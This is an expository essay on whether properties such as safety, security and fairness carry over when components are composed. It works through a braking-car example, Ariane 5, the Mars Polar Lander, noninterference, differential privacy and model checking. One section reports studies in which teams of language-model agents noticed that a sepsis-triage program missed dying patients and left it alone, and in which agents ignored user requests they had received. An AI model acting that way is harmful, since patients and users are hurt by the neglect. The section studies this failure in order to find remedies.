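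The derivation also reveals an unstated assumption that the brakes reach full force instantly. If they need 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, the car can travel another 4 m in that time, so a 28 m threshold is unsafe and raising it to 32 m makes it safe.

Calculating T from the contracts around the controller is an example of the quotient. An engineer can also fix T at 28 and solve for the perception contract. Suppose a supplier offers a component with an error of up to 2 m that reports every 0.05 seconds, during which the car travels 1 m. The total is still 25 + 2 + 1 = 28, so the car would be safe. But an engineer who goes by refinement alone would reject the component, because the perception contract in the table allows an error of only 1 m. Refining every component contract is enough to keep the guarantee for the whole, but it is not always necessary, because the designers could have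 divided the safety margin differently between accuracy and speed of reporting.

If rain limits the brakes to 5 m/s², the car needs 400/10 = 40 m to stop. It still starts braking when the estimated distance falls to 28 m or less, at a true distance between 25 and 29 m, so it hits the obstacle at 38 to 44 km/h. The perception component was accurate to within 1 m, the controller braked when it should, and the brakes satisfied their contract, which covered only dry roads. The assumption that failed was that the road is dry, and it appears in the contract for the whole car because no component could guarantee it.

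If the brakes' contract had guaranteed a deceleration of 8 m/s² with no assumption about the road, the brakes would have been at fault for the same crash. The people who write the contracts therefore decide where responsibility for a failure lies.

Designers could set T to 40 + 1 + 2 = 43 m to cover both kinds of road. On a dry road the car would then stop at least 15 m short of the obstacle, and it would often start to brake while the driver still had time to steer around it. Designers could instead add a component that measures the road's grip and set T to 28 or 43 m accordingly. That component would need its own contract, which would add another assumption to the list.

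In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) divide an emergency braking system into the same three parts. Their contract for the filter that can override the throttle requires full braking whenever the measured distance is at or below a buffer plus the largest possible measurement error. That error accounts for the extra metre in the 28. They proved in Lean 4, a language whose proofs a computer checks, that the filter meets its contract. Pacti handled many of the steps from component contracts to the whole car, but the last step needed a long proof by hand because it involves nonlinear arithmetic with rounding, and no algorithm can settle all questions of that kind. Perception's 1 m is by far the hardest line in the table to establish, because perception is a neural network.

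### Two components that rely on each other

The assumptions in the table run in one direction, from the brakes and the controller back to perception and the road, but assumptions are often circular. Suppose the car also steers itself to stay in its lane. The camera can locate the lane markings as long as the car stays between them, and the steering can keep the car there as long as the camera locates the markings correctly.

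In ordinary logic, the two guarantees together do not prove that the camera is always right or that the car always stays in its lane. The guarantees are "if the camera is always right, the car always stays in its lane" and "if the car always stays in its lane, the camera is always right." Both are true even when the car has left the road and the camera, which sees only grass, is wrong.

The argument becomes sound if the contracts refer to time. Suppose the camera guarantees a correct report at each reading, provided the car was in its lane at every earlier reading, and the steering guarantees that the car is in its lane at each reading, provided every earlier report was correct. Both guarantees hold at the first reading because there are no earlier readings. If every report has been correct and the car has been in its lane at every reading so far, both assumptions are true at the next reading,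 so both guarantees hold there too. By induction, every report is correct and the car is in its lane at every reading.

This is proof by induction over time, and Misra and Chandy built it into their assertions. A process must keep its guarantee up to the present moment if the other processes have met its assumptions up to the moment before.

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport developed the idea further in *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems*, a paper from the 1990s. In their example two processes share the numbers a and b. The first may change a only when a is greater than b, and the second may change b only when b is greater than a. An engineer wants to replace both with more detailed versions. The detailed version of the first process is correct provided that b does not change while a is greater than b, and the same goes for the second with the letters exchanged. Roughly, their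 theorem requires three proofs:

1. The detailed first process meets its specification if its assumption about b is true.
2. The detailed second process meets its specification if its assumption about a is true.
3. The two original specifications together imply both assumptions.

Induction over time justifies the third step, which looks circular because it uses the specifications that the first two steps are meant to establish. An assumption such as "b does not change while a is greater than b" is usually much shorter than the full description of the second process, so using it avoids reasoning about the detailed versions of both processes at once.

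Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, apply the same division of labour to invariants. An invariant for a whole distributed system must remain true after every step that any part of the system can take, so it tends to be large and hard to find. Dardik and Kang split the system into components, give each one a contract, and look for an invariant that proves the contract and only has to remain true after that component's own steps. Together, these smaller invariants form an invariant for the whole system. They tested the method on an industrial protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent. Existing automatic methods could not find an invariant for this protocol, but Dardik and Kang found one with some human help. An engineer using the method must first find suitable assumptions, which can be a large part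 of the work.

Induction over time works for safety properties, which guarantee that nothing bad has happened so far, but not for liveness properties, which guarantee that something good will eventually happen. Suppose the car has to move off uphill after its emergency stop. The brake controller guarantees to release the brakes once the engine is pulling, so that the car doesn't roll backwards. The engine controller guarantees to make the engine pull once the brakes are off, so that it doesn't strain against them. Each controller waits for the other, so the car never moves. Both contracts still hold, because neither assumption ever comes true.

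The earlier argument fails here because it relies on there being a first moment at which something goes wrong, and the hill start has no such moment. However long the car has been standing there, the engine might still start to pull in the next second. Adding a deadline does not help, because "release the brakes within one second of the engine pulling" also holds if the engine never pulls. The hill start also lacks the starting point that the lane-keeping argument had, the first reading, at which both guarantees held without any assumption. Repairing the argument requires one component to act without waiting for the other. For instance, the engine controller could guarantee that the engine will pull within a second of the driver pressing the pedal, whether or not the brakes are on.

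Pacti avoids the problem by rejecting some circular dependencies. If two components feed each other, and the assumptions of both depend on what they receive, the tool reports that it cannot compose their contracts. This rules out unsound arguments, but also some sound ones.

### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movements and reports them to the main computer. Engineers had reused this component almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked.

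Part of its software aligns the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, that part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a late interruption of the countdown would not require a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

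During those 40 seconds the software calculated the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed, and converted it from a 64-bit number into a signed 16-bit integer, which can be at most 32,767. On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias stayed well below that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the flight sequence the value no longer fitted. The conversion failed, and the unit's processor shut down, as its specification required after any such error.

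The rocket's backup unit, which had identical hardware and software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had never occurred, and the air pressure tore the rocket apart.

In contract terms, the conversion assumed that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits and guaranteed a correct result if it did. The assumption held for Ariane 4's flight path but not for Ariane 5's. The shutdown specification also assumed that any error would be a random hardware fault, in which case switching off the faulty unit and using the healthy one makes sense. But two copies of the same software do not fail independently when the cause is in the software. The system failed even though the supplier had built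 the component to specification.

The engineers knew the conversion could fail. They had identified seven variables with this risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The board found no sign that anyone had used flight path data to check this. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the component's specification. Suppliers therefore did not test the unit on that flight path, and the project's full simulations replaced the real units with software models, partly because the units already counted as qualified. When investigators ran the real software with the actual flight path, it failed just as it had in flight.

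Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the real error behind the Ariane 5 crash was reusing a component without a precise specification. Meyer had designed the programming language Eiffel, which lets programmers write preconditions and postconditions into the code and have them checked as the program runs. The limit on the horizontal bias was stated only in an obscure part of a project document. If it had been a precondition in the code, they wrote, the engineers would "probably" have avoided the crash. Tests might have triggered the check and, more importantly, any competent quality team would have checked whether Ariane 5 met every precondition. They conceded that the project would probably have turned the checks off during the flight to save processor time.

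Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, replied in a draft, *Critique of "The lessons of Ariane"* (1997). He doubted that the team would have written down a condition it considered improbable, or written it correctly. The sample precondition in the article had an upper limit but no lower one, so it would have let through a large negative number that also fails to fit. Reviewers inside the supplier could not have checked the limit against Ariane 5's flight path, because the specification did not contain that path. Tests with Ariane 4 data would never have violated the precondition. If the check had stayed on during the flight, someone would still have had to decide what the unit should do when the check failed. Garlington pointed out that a full test with the real units would have exposed the fault without any contracts.

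Jézéquel and Meyer then defended a more modest claim. Meyer wrote that it would be silly to call contracts the only method that could have found the flaw. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the Ariane software, thought clear interface requirements were sensible but found the case for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing", because almost any extra care at this point would have avoided the crash. Jézéquel agreed that contracts are neither sufficient nor necessary, but he thought it necessary to check a component's specification before using it in a new setting.

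Peter Ladkin, who reviewed the dispute in 1998, classified the fault as a requirements error, for which the most natural fix would have been a better requirements process. He considered the original argument for contracts mistaken but accepted something close to its conclusion, that engineers should document every assumption about the range of a value and that whoever examines the system's safety should have to look at each one.

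Garlington's doubt that anyone would have recorded the assumption seems overstated, because the inquiry shows that engineers had singled out this conversion and discussed it. His point about the flight path is harder to answer. Nobody can compare a limit of 32,767 with a flight whose numbers are missing, and a contract does not supply them. But if engineers had derived the rocket's contract from its components' contracts, the assumption would have stayed on the list until someone proved or accepted it. The Ariane 4 engineers had accepted it, and they were right for their rocket. Their successors might have recalculated the value or copied the old answer because the component had always worked.

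## Which properties carry over from components to the whole system

For the braking car, three contracts and some arithmetic were enough to derive that the car stops in time. Premise 2 requires such a derivation for whatever property people want the whole system to have, but this isn't always possible. A system can lack some properties even if every component has them. Whether this can happen to a property depends largely on whether one run of the system is enough to show that the property has been violated.

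A single trace in which the car hits the obstacle proves that the car does not meet its contract, whatever happens in its other runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a requirement a trace property, meaning a set of acceptable traces. A system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

### Joining components removes behaviours

Suppose the controller never releases the brakes during an emergency stop while the car is still moving, whatever estimates it receives. On a test bench, it can produce a trace for every sequence of estimates an engineer could feed it. Inside the car, it receives only the sequences that perception produces. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, define composition accordingly, with a joint trace being possible exactly when each component's part of it is a trace that component could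 have produced alone.

Joining can therefore take traces away from a component but never gives it new ones. If T is the set of traces the controller can produce on the bench, T′ the set that remains possible in the car, and P the set that the property allows, then

T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P,

so the controller still has the property after assembly.

This argument holds only if the bench traces cover every input the controller could receive, and the controller's listed inputs and outputs are its only contact with the rest of the car. For example, a controller that overheats next to the engine may behave in ways it never did on the bench. Even when both conditions are met, the argument guarantees only that the component contracts stay true, and engineers still have to derive from them that the car stops in time.

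Removing traces from a component can make it lose a property. For example, an engine may be able to reach 6,000 revolutions per minute on a bench, but not in a car with a limiter set to 5,000. "The engine can reach 6,000" means that there is a trace in which it does, and the limiter removes all such traces.

### Requirements that compare runs

Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a requirement on a system's whole set of traces. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of traces is one of them. Every trace property can be rewritten as a hyperproperty, but many hyperproperties have no equivalent trace property.

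"The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a trace property because we can check each run separately, but "the mean over all runs is under one second" is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Suppose nine runs average 0.5 seconds and the tenth averages 3 seconds, giving an overall mean of 0.75 seconds. If connecting the system to another component rules out six of the fast runs, the mean rises to 1.125 seconds, and the system violates the second requirement even though no run has become slower.

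Secrecy also can't be checked from a single trace. Suppose some users of a system have a high security clearance and others a low one. Noninterference requires, roughly, that deleting everything the high users typed would not change the outputs the low users see. Whether a system satisfies this depends on which other traces are possible.

Hyperproperties are also an exception to the rule that a buyer can accept any refinement of the requested component without looking inside. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is, so the system meets the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a refinement, because it does nothing the original couldn't do, but it violates the policy by revealing the secret.

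Refinement preserves some hyperproperties. One example requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to low users continue to look the same. A violation is a pair of runs, and refinement only removes runs, so it cannot create a violation. The unpredictable system violates this stricter requirement even before refinement, so the supplier would never have had a secure original to refine.

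### Two secure systems that leak when joined

McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked whether secure systems stay secure when they are connected. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report for the US Air Force that McCullough co-wrote, give an example of secure systems that do not. They define security with a variant of noninterference for unpredictable systems: whatever low-clearance users see, they must not be able to rule out any sequence of secret inputs.

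System A receives secret messages and can also send them at any time. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then publicly reports whether the total number of secret messages it received and sent before the stop was odd or even. Someone who sees "odd" learns nothing about the messages A received, because three incoming messages would give that result, and so would two incoming and one outgoing. System B works the same way, except that it receives the "stop" signal instead of announcing it. Each system is secure by itself.

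When A and B are connected, A's secret messages and its "stop" go to B, and B's secret messages go to A. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If five messages pass between them and one more reaches A from outside, A counts six and reports "even", while B counts five and reports "odd". Without outside messages, the reports always agree. A low user can therefore compare the reports to learn whether the number of outside messages was odd or even, and if the reports disagree, at least one secret message must have come in.

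In isolation, the outgoing messages added noise that hid the number of incoming ones. In the joint system, both counts contain the same noise, so comparing the reports cancels it. A's security depended on having traces with the same report but different numbers of secret inputs. For the joint system to be secure, a low user who sees the reports disagree would need to consider it possible that nothing came in from outside, but the joint system has no such trace.

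The semantics of the two systems still composes, so anyone who has the full sets of traces of A and B can compute the traces of the pair and find the leak. But the short statement that each system leaks nothing doesn't establish that the pair leaks nothing, and an engineer who has to go back to the full sets of traces loses much of the saving claimed in premise 3.

Brackin and colleagues repair the definition with a stricter property, restrictiveness, which also requires a system to respond to a low input in the same way whether or not a secret input came just before it. B fails this test because one more secret message before "stop" changes the report. They prove that any system built by connecting restrictive systems is also restrictive.

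Changing how the systems are connected can also help. A and B send messages to each other, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no such feedback. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared several security properties and found that they generally survive when one system only feeds the next, but far fewer survive feedback. Separability survives both. It requires every secret history to be compatible with every public one, which also rules out some harmless systems. Zakinthinos and Lee point out that a machine that only copies public events into a secret archive leaks nothing, but fails separability because its secret activity depends on its public activity. They define a weaker property that permits this machine and prove that it still composes.

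### Fair filters and unfair results

Fairness compares how a system treats different people, so it too can disappear when components are combined. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups and invites only those who pass two filters:

| | Pass the first filter | Pass the second filter | Pass both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group X | 50 | the same 50 | 50 |
| Group Y | 50 | the other 50 | 0 |

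Suppose a person must pass two filters, each of which accepts half of group X and half of group Y. An auditor who tests the filters one at a time finds no difference between the groups. But if the filters accept the same half of group X and opposite halves of group Y, together they accept half of group X and nobody from group Y. This overlap can't be worked out from the separate pass rates. Engineers who add up the error rates of components face the same problem, because the errors may be correlated.

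In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) mainly study a stricter definition, individual fairness. It requires that the difference between two people's chances of a positive decision be no greater than a measure of how different they are for the task. They prove that this property can also fail when fair components are combined, for instance when two advertisers compete to show an ad to the same person.

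Components that are each fair can form an unfair system. Suppose two people are equally suited to a job, and the job advertiser bids for each with probability 0.5, which is fair. A grocery service bids for the first with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, which is also fair because the first buys far more groceries. If the grocery service wins every tie, meaning every case where both bid for the same person, the first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the second with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two tasks on which people differ, there are classifiers that are fair alone but unfair in combination under every tie-breaking rule.

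The problem can be fixed without changing the classifiers. The platform first picks one advertiser at random, and only that advertiser decides whether to bid. If each advertiser is picked half the time, each person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.25. However, the platform shows fewer advertisements this way.

Colleges that are each fair may or may not be fair as a set. Suppose two students' qualifications differ by 0.1, and every college admits one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.2. Each college is fair because the gap in probability is no larger than the gap in qualifications. But if both students apply to five such colleges, which decide independently, their chances of at least one place are 0.41 and 0.67, a gap of 0.26. With two colleges and admission probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the chances are 0.75 and 0.84, so the gap is only 0.09 and the set is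 fair. More generally, Dwork and Ilvento prove that if a set of colleges is fair and gives everyone at least an even chance of a place, it stays fair when another fair college that also gives everyone at least an even chance is added.

Comparing group averages can also raise a false alarm. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 0.75 chance of acceptance, while half of the other group has a 0.5 chance and half is certain to be accepted, so the averages are equal. The average chances of being accepted at least once in two independent attempts are 0.9375 and 0.875. A test of group parity now reports a violation, even though the individuals' chances are closer together than before. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system cannot establish whether the system is fair or unfair.

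### Definitions that were built to compose

Differential privacy compares runs too, but it composes. Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistics computed from personal data. A release M has privacy loss ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 1.105 times as likely. If a hospital publishes ten such statistics, each with fresh random noise, the probabilities multiply, so the combined factor is at most e^1.0, or about 2.72. The ten releases together therefore have a total ε of at most 1.0. This bound holds even if someone chooses each statistic after seeing the earlier results. The hospital can set a limit on total ε and stop publishing when it reaches that limit, without analysing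 all the releases together.

Each published figure needs fresh noise, for the same reason that A and B leaked. Suppose the hospital publishes its number of HIV patients on Monday and again on Tuesday, after one new patient has arrived, and adds the same random number both times. Anyone can subtract Monday's figure from Tuesday's and learn whether the new patient has HIV.

In 2001 Ran Canetti proposed universal composability, a definition of protocol security designed for composition. Many earlier definitions considered a protocol running alone, and some protocols that satisfied them became insecure when several copies ran at once. Canetti's definition compares the protocol with an ideal version in which a fully trusted party does the job. An outside program called the environment supplies the inputs, receives the outputs and can exchange messages with the attacker throughout. The protocol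 is secure if every attack on it has a counterpart on the ideal version such that no efficient environment can distinguish the two, except with negligible probability.

Since the environment stands for all the other software that might be running, the definition covers composition. A designer can analyse a larger system as if it used the ideal versions and then put in the real protocols. The trivial fully abstract semantics also took every surrounding program into account, which made it useless in practice. Canetti's definition is usable because a cryptographer can describe the matching attack on the ideal version once and prove that it works in any environment. But Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed that two parties cannot meet the definition even for the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope without trusted help, such as a random string that both accept.

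Whether Premise 2 holds therefore depends partly on design. When the obvious property doesn't compose, researchers can sometimes find a stronger one that does and that still implies what people wanted. The stronger property may rule out acceptable systems, as separability does, or require extra machinery.

### Leveson and the Mars Polar Lander

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its individual components. Full braking, for example, can prevent a crash in one situation and cause one in another. The trade magazine Control quotes Leveson as saying that "increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed". She attributes these accidents to the design and to how components interact, so more reliable components would not prevent them.

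NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, had sensors to detect when its legs touched the ground, so that the software could switch off the descent engines. According to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), which summarises Leveson's study of such losses, engineers knew that the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software most likely treated this signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres up. *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, in the Los Angeles Times, puts the impact speed at about 50 miles per hour (80 km/h).

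On this account, the legs unfolded as intended, the sensors behaved as their engineers expected, and the software met its requirements. The newspaper called the explanation almost certain, but SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists premature engine shutdown as one of several causes the investigating board judged plausible.

A defender of composition can reply that engineers have to write the requirement for the whole system first and then divide it among the components. Here, the engines must run until the lander is on the ground. Everybody knew that the sensors could also signal when the legs unfolded, so the software had to ignore those signals. An engineer who tried to derive the lander's safety from the component specifications would have found this condition missing, just as the derivation for the car exposed the missing three metres in the braking threshold.

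Leveson's own method, STAMP, also has engineers begin with the whole system, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. According to *System safety engineering* (2014), analysts first identify the system's safety constraints. At the pesticide plant in Bhopal, for example, one constraint was that the chemical MIC must never come into contact with water.

Accepting the reply, however, means giving up the hope that someone could certify components as safe and let others assemble them freely. A supplier can certify how a touchdown sensor behaves, including its false signals, but whether that behaviour is acceptable depends on the lander, so engineers have to divide the requirement again for every new design. It also means accepting that the derivation covers only the dangers that somebody has turned into a requirement. To find those dangers, people have to study the whole system, including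 influences that may not appear in any list of inputs and outputs, such as the effect of an unfolding leg on a sensor.

### Safe agents in unsafe teams

Developers usually evaluate the safety of a language model as a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour carries over to a team whose agents all run on the same model. In their first task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500.

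No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a perfect program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent that wrote the whole program with a team of nine, in which a manager split the work into eight modules and gave each to a coder. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five of Anthropic's Claude models.

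Programs written by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a small gap on one task was no reason to expect a small gap on another.

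Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the assembled program, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix the problem. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage, pooled across models, from 24 points to 4. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

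Having the agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the single agent's level.

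Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people. Across 77 scenarios they compared a coordinator, one agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send each other messages. In three of their four settings, the users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, or a clinic's full calendar. The scores are percentages of the best possible result, or in the clinic the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out:

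| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged a shared food order or booking, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. With the shared computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. But when Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents stricter instructions about booking urgent patients, the Opus 5 team's score rose to 95%, above the coordinator's.

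The scores in both studies are averages over many runs, so they are formally hyperproperties, like the mean response time, but that is not why they fell. Some agents in the sepsis teams noticed the harm and left it alone. Joining components gives none of them new traces, so a model that tried to fix any harm it noticed, in every run and under any instructions, would still do so in a team. These models therefore never had that trace property. The single-agent tests covered only runs in which one agent was responsible for the whole task. In contract terms, that responsibility was an unstated assumption, and the manager made it false by handing out modules.

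Other teams never tested the assembled program, and their failure resembles the Mars Polar Lander's. No one was assigned to test the whole, so every coder could complete its module as instructed while the program missed dying patients. The agents in *Worse Together* were not instructed to maximise the group's result either. Each served its own user, and serving one user well does not imply a good result for all of them.

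One remedy in the food and booking setting enforced a trace property directly. Agents often placed an order before reading their messages, so Paliskara and colleagues made the platform block checkout while any message was unread. When they reran episodes in which Opus 5 teams had failed to honour the request, 73% of the reruns succeeded with the block, against 46% without it. The block works the same way whatever model the agents run on, but it only ensures that a request reaches the agent. In the original runs, teams ignored between a third and almost half of the requests that the ordering agent had already received.

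## What component-by-component proof has achieved in ordinary software

Premise 3 is that deriving a property of a system from its components takes less work than analysing the whole, and that the result is strong enough to be useful. The premise is most likely to hold for ordinary software, because people wrote every component by hand and computer scientists have been proving such programs correct for about fifty years.

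### State explosion

A model checker is a program that visits every state a system can reach and looks for one that violates the specification. It can check a component with ten states instantly. But ten such components running in parallel can have up to ten billion joint states, and an eleventh can multiply that by ten. This growth is called state explosion. If the checker could examine each component alone, it would visit only 100 states, though it would also have to show that the components' contracts fit together.

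In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) greatly reduce the work of checking two-phase commit, a database protocol. In this protocol, a transaction manager asks several resource managers whether they can carry out a transaction. If all of them say they are prepared, it tells them to commit; otherwise, it tells them to abort. No two resource managers may disagree about whether the transaction was committed or aborted. With nine resource managers, a standard model checker proved this in nearly ten minutes, after generating over 10 million states. With ten, it had checked over 48 million states after an hour and still hadn't finished. Dardik and colleagues then split the protocol into four components: the resource managers, the messages, and two parts of the transaction manager's memory. Checking these took 1 minute and 32 seconds and at most 261,002 states.

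The method joins the components one at a time. After each step it merges all states that behave identically when interacting with the remaining components, so the intermediate results stay small. It also stops early if the components joined so far are enough to prove the property.

Splitting a system can also make the check slower. A component checked alone may receive inputs it would never get inside the system, so it can have many states that the whole system never reaches. Dardik and colleagues therefore regroup the components before checking them, and run several promising groupings in parallel. They describe their tool as competitive with the standard checker across a whole set of protocols, with large savings in some cases.

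Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tested how often splitting a system helps verification in *Breaking up is hard to do*. They took a set of systems and properties and tried every way of dividing each system into two subsystems, using two verification tools. Because the systems contained repeated tasks, the researchers could enlarge each one by adding copies and see which approach failed first.

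Each subsystem needed an assumption about the other. Writing thousands of these by hand would have been impractical, so an algorithm learned them. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) describes how the algorithm starts with a rough assumption and corrects it whenever the verifier finds a run that shows it to be wrong. Each correction needs further checks, which reduce the saving.

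The divided approach could handle a larger system than checking the whole in only a few cases, and then only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh and colleagues tried every two-way split, so a poor choice of split can't explain the result. Splitting a system into more components might still help, as might assumptions written by hand by someone who understands the design. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, had already found that success on large problems depended critically on building suitable "abstraction modules", simplified models that stand in for parts of the system.

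Amla, Emerson and colleagues (2003), in *Abstract Patterns of Compositional Reasoning*, call composition essential for managing state explosion, but note that the restrictions that keep it sound usually make some properties impossible to prove. Pacti's ban on composing certain circular contracts is one such restriction.

### Lamport's objection

A model checker can check a system without human insight if it has enough time and memory. When a system is too large for a model checker, people have to write proofs, and computer scientists disagree about whether dividing the system into components makes the proofs easier to write.

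Willem-Paul de Roever was a leading advocate of proving software correct component by component. On this view, the main advantage is that engineers can verify a design while they are still making it, and a team can later change its component without disturbing the other teams' proofs. If verification had to wait for the finished program, engineers would discover a mistake in the initial division into components only at the end.

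Lamport helped prove the theorem that lets two components rely on each other, but in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* (1998) he argues that using such a theorem can only add work. To show that a system maintains an invariant, someone has to check every kind of step that any component can take. Dividing the system leaves all those steps to check, and someone also has to invent an assumption for each component and prove that the other components satisfy it. At best, the engineer does the same steps as in a direct proof, in a different order.

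Lamport accepted breaking a proof into smaller pieces, as mathematicians always do, but objected to making the pieces follow the boundaries between components. He compared this to calculating the strength of a bridge by dividing it into smaller bridges, and in a note on *Composition* called the whole approach "rather silly".

Lamport's two rules of thumb were that a proof's length is proportional to the length of the system's description times the length of its invariant, and that the invariant's length is proportional to the description's. The proof therefore grows with the square of the description's length. One algorithm for managing a computer's cache took 50 lines to describe, and the corresponding protocol for a real computer took 1,900, so Lamport expected the second proof to be about 1,500 times as long as the first.

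Under these rules, dividing a system into components shortens the proof if each component's invariant is only as long as its own description. Ten components of 190 lines each would then need 10 × 190² = 361,000 units of proof, while the whole would need 1,900² = 3,610,000, ten times as much. But Lamport pointed out that when two components communicate, the invariant for one generally has to mention the variables of the other.

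Dardik and Kang's method, the most direct test of this point, looks for a local invariant for each component. They found evidence that searching for several small invariants can be more efficient than searching for one large one, but their case studies covered only two protocols, two-phase commit and the MongoDB protocol.

Their result is compatible with Lamport's argument, because the local invariants together form an ordinary invariant for the whole system, which someone could have used in a direct proof. Dividing the system helped to find the proof, while Lamport's claim was about the work in the proof itself. But he also listed discovering the invariant among the hard parts, and whoever pays for verification also pays for that search. Comparing only finished proofs therefore understates the case that division reduces the cost of verification.

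Lamport allowed two exceptions. Division is worth the trouble if it makes the parts small enough for a model checker, because a computer then does most of the proof. It is also unavoidable for a component that people want to use in several systems. In 1997 he thought the second case was unlikely to be a practical concern within 15 years.

### A compiler with a proof

The best-known successes of software verification are components that many systems can share. One is CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions for a processor, so a mistake in it can break a correct program. CompCert translates in a long series of passes. Leroy's team proved that each pass's output behaves as its input's semantics allows, and a computer checked the proofs. These proofs chain together like Hoare triples,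 and anyone who compiles a program with CompCert benefits from them without repeating the work.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compared CompCert with compilers that had no such proof. They wrote a tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. Csmith avoids operations whose effect the C standard leaves undefined, so each program has a single correct output. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, usually one whose output differs from the majority.

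Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert had bugs too, but they were outside the proof. Six were in the front end, which reads the programmer's text and which nobody had verified at the time. For example, one program tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled code returned false because CompCert had mishandled the minus sign. Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the bad instruction.

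The middle part of a compiler rearranges programs to make them faster. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in this part of CompCert, even after about six years of processor time, though they found some in every other compiler they tested. They took this as strong evidence for developing such optimisations together with proofs of their correctness.

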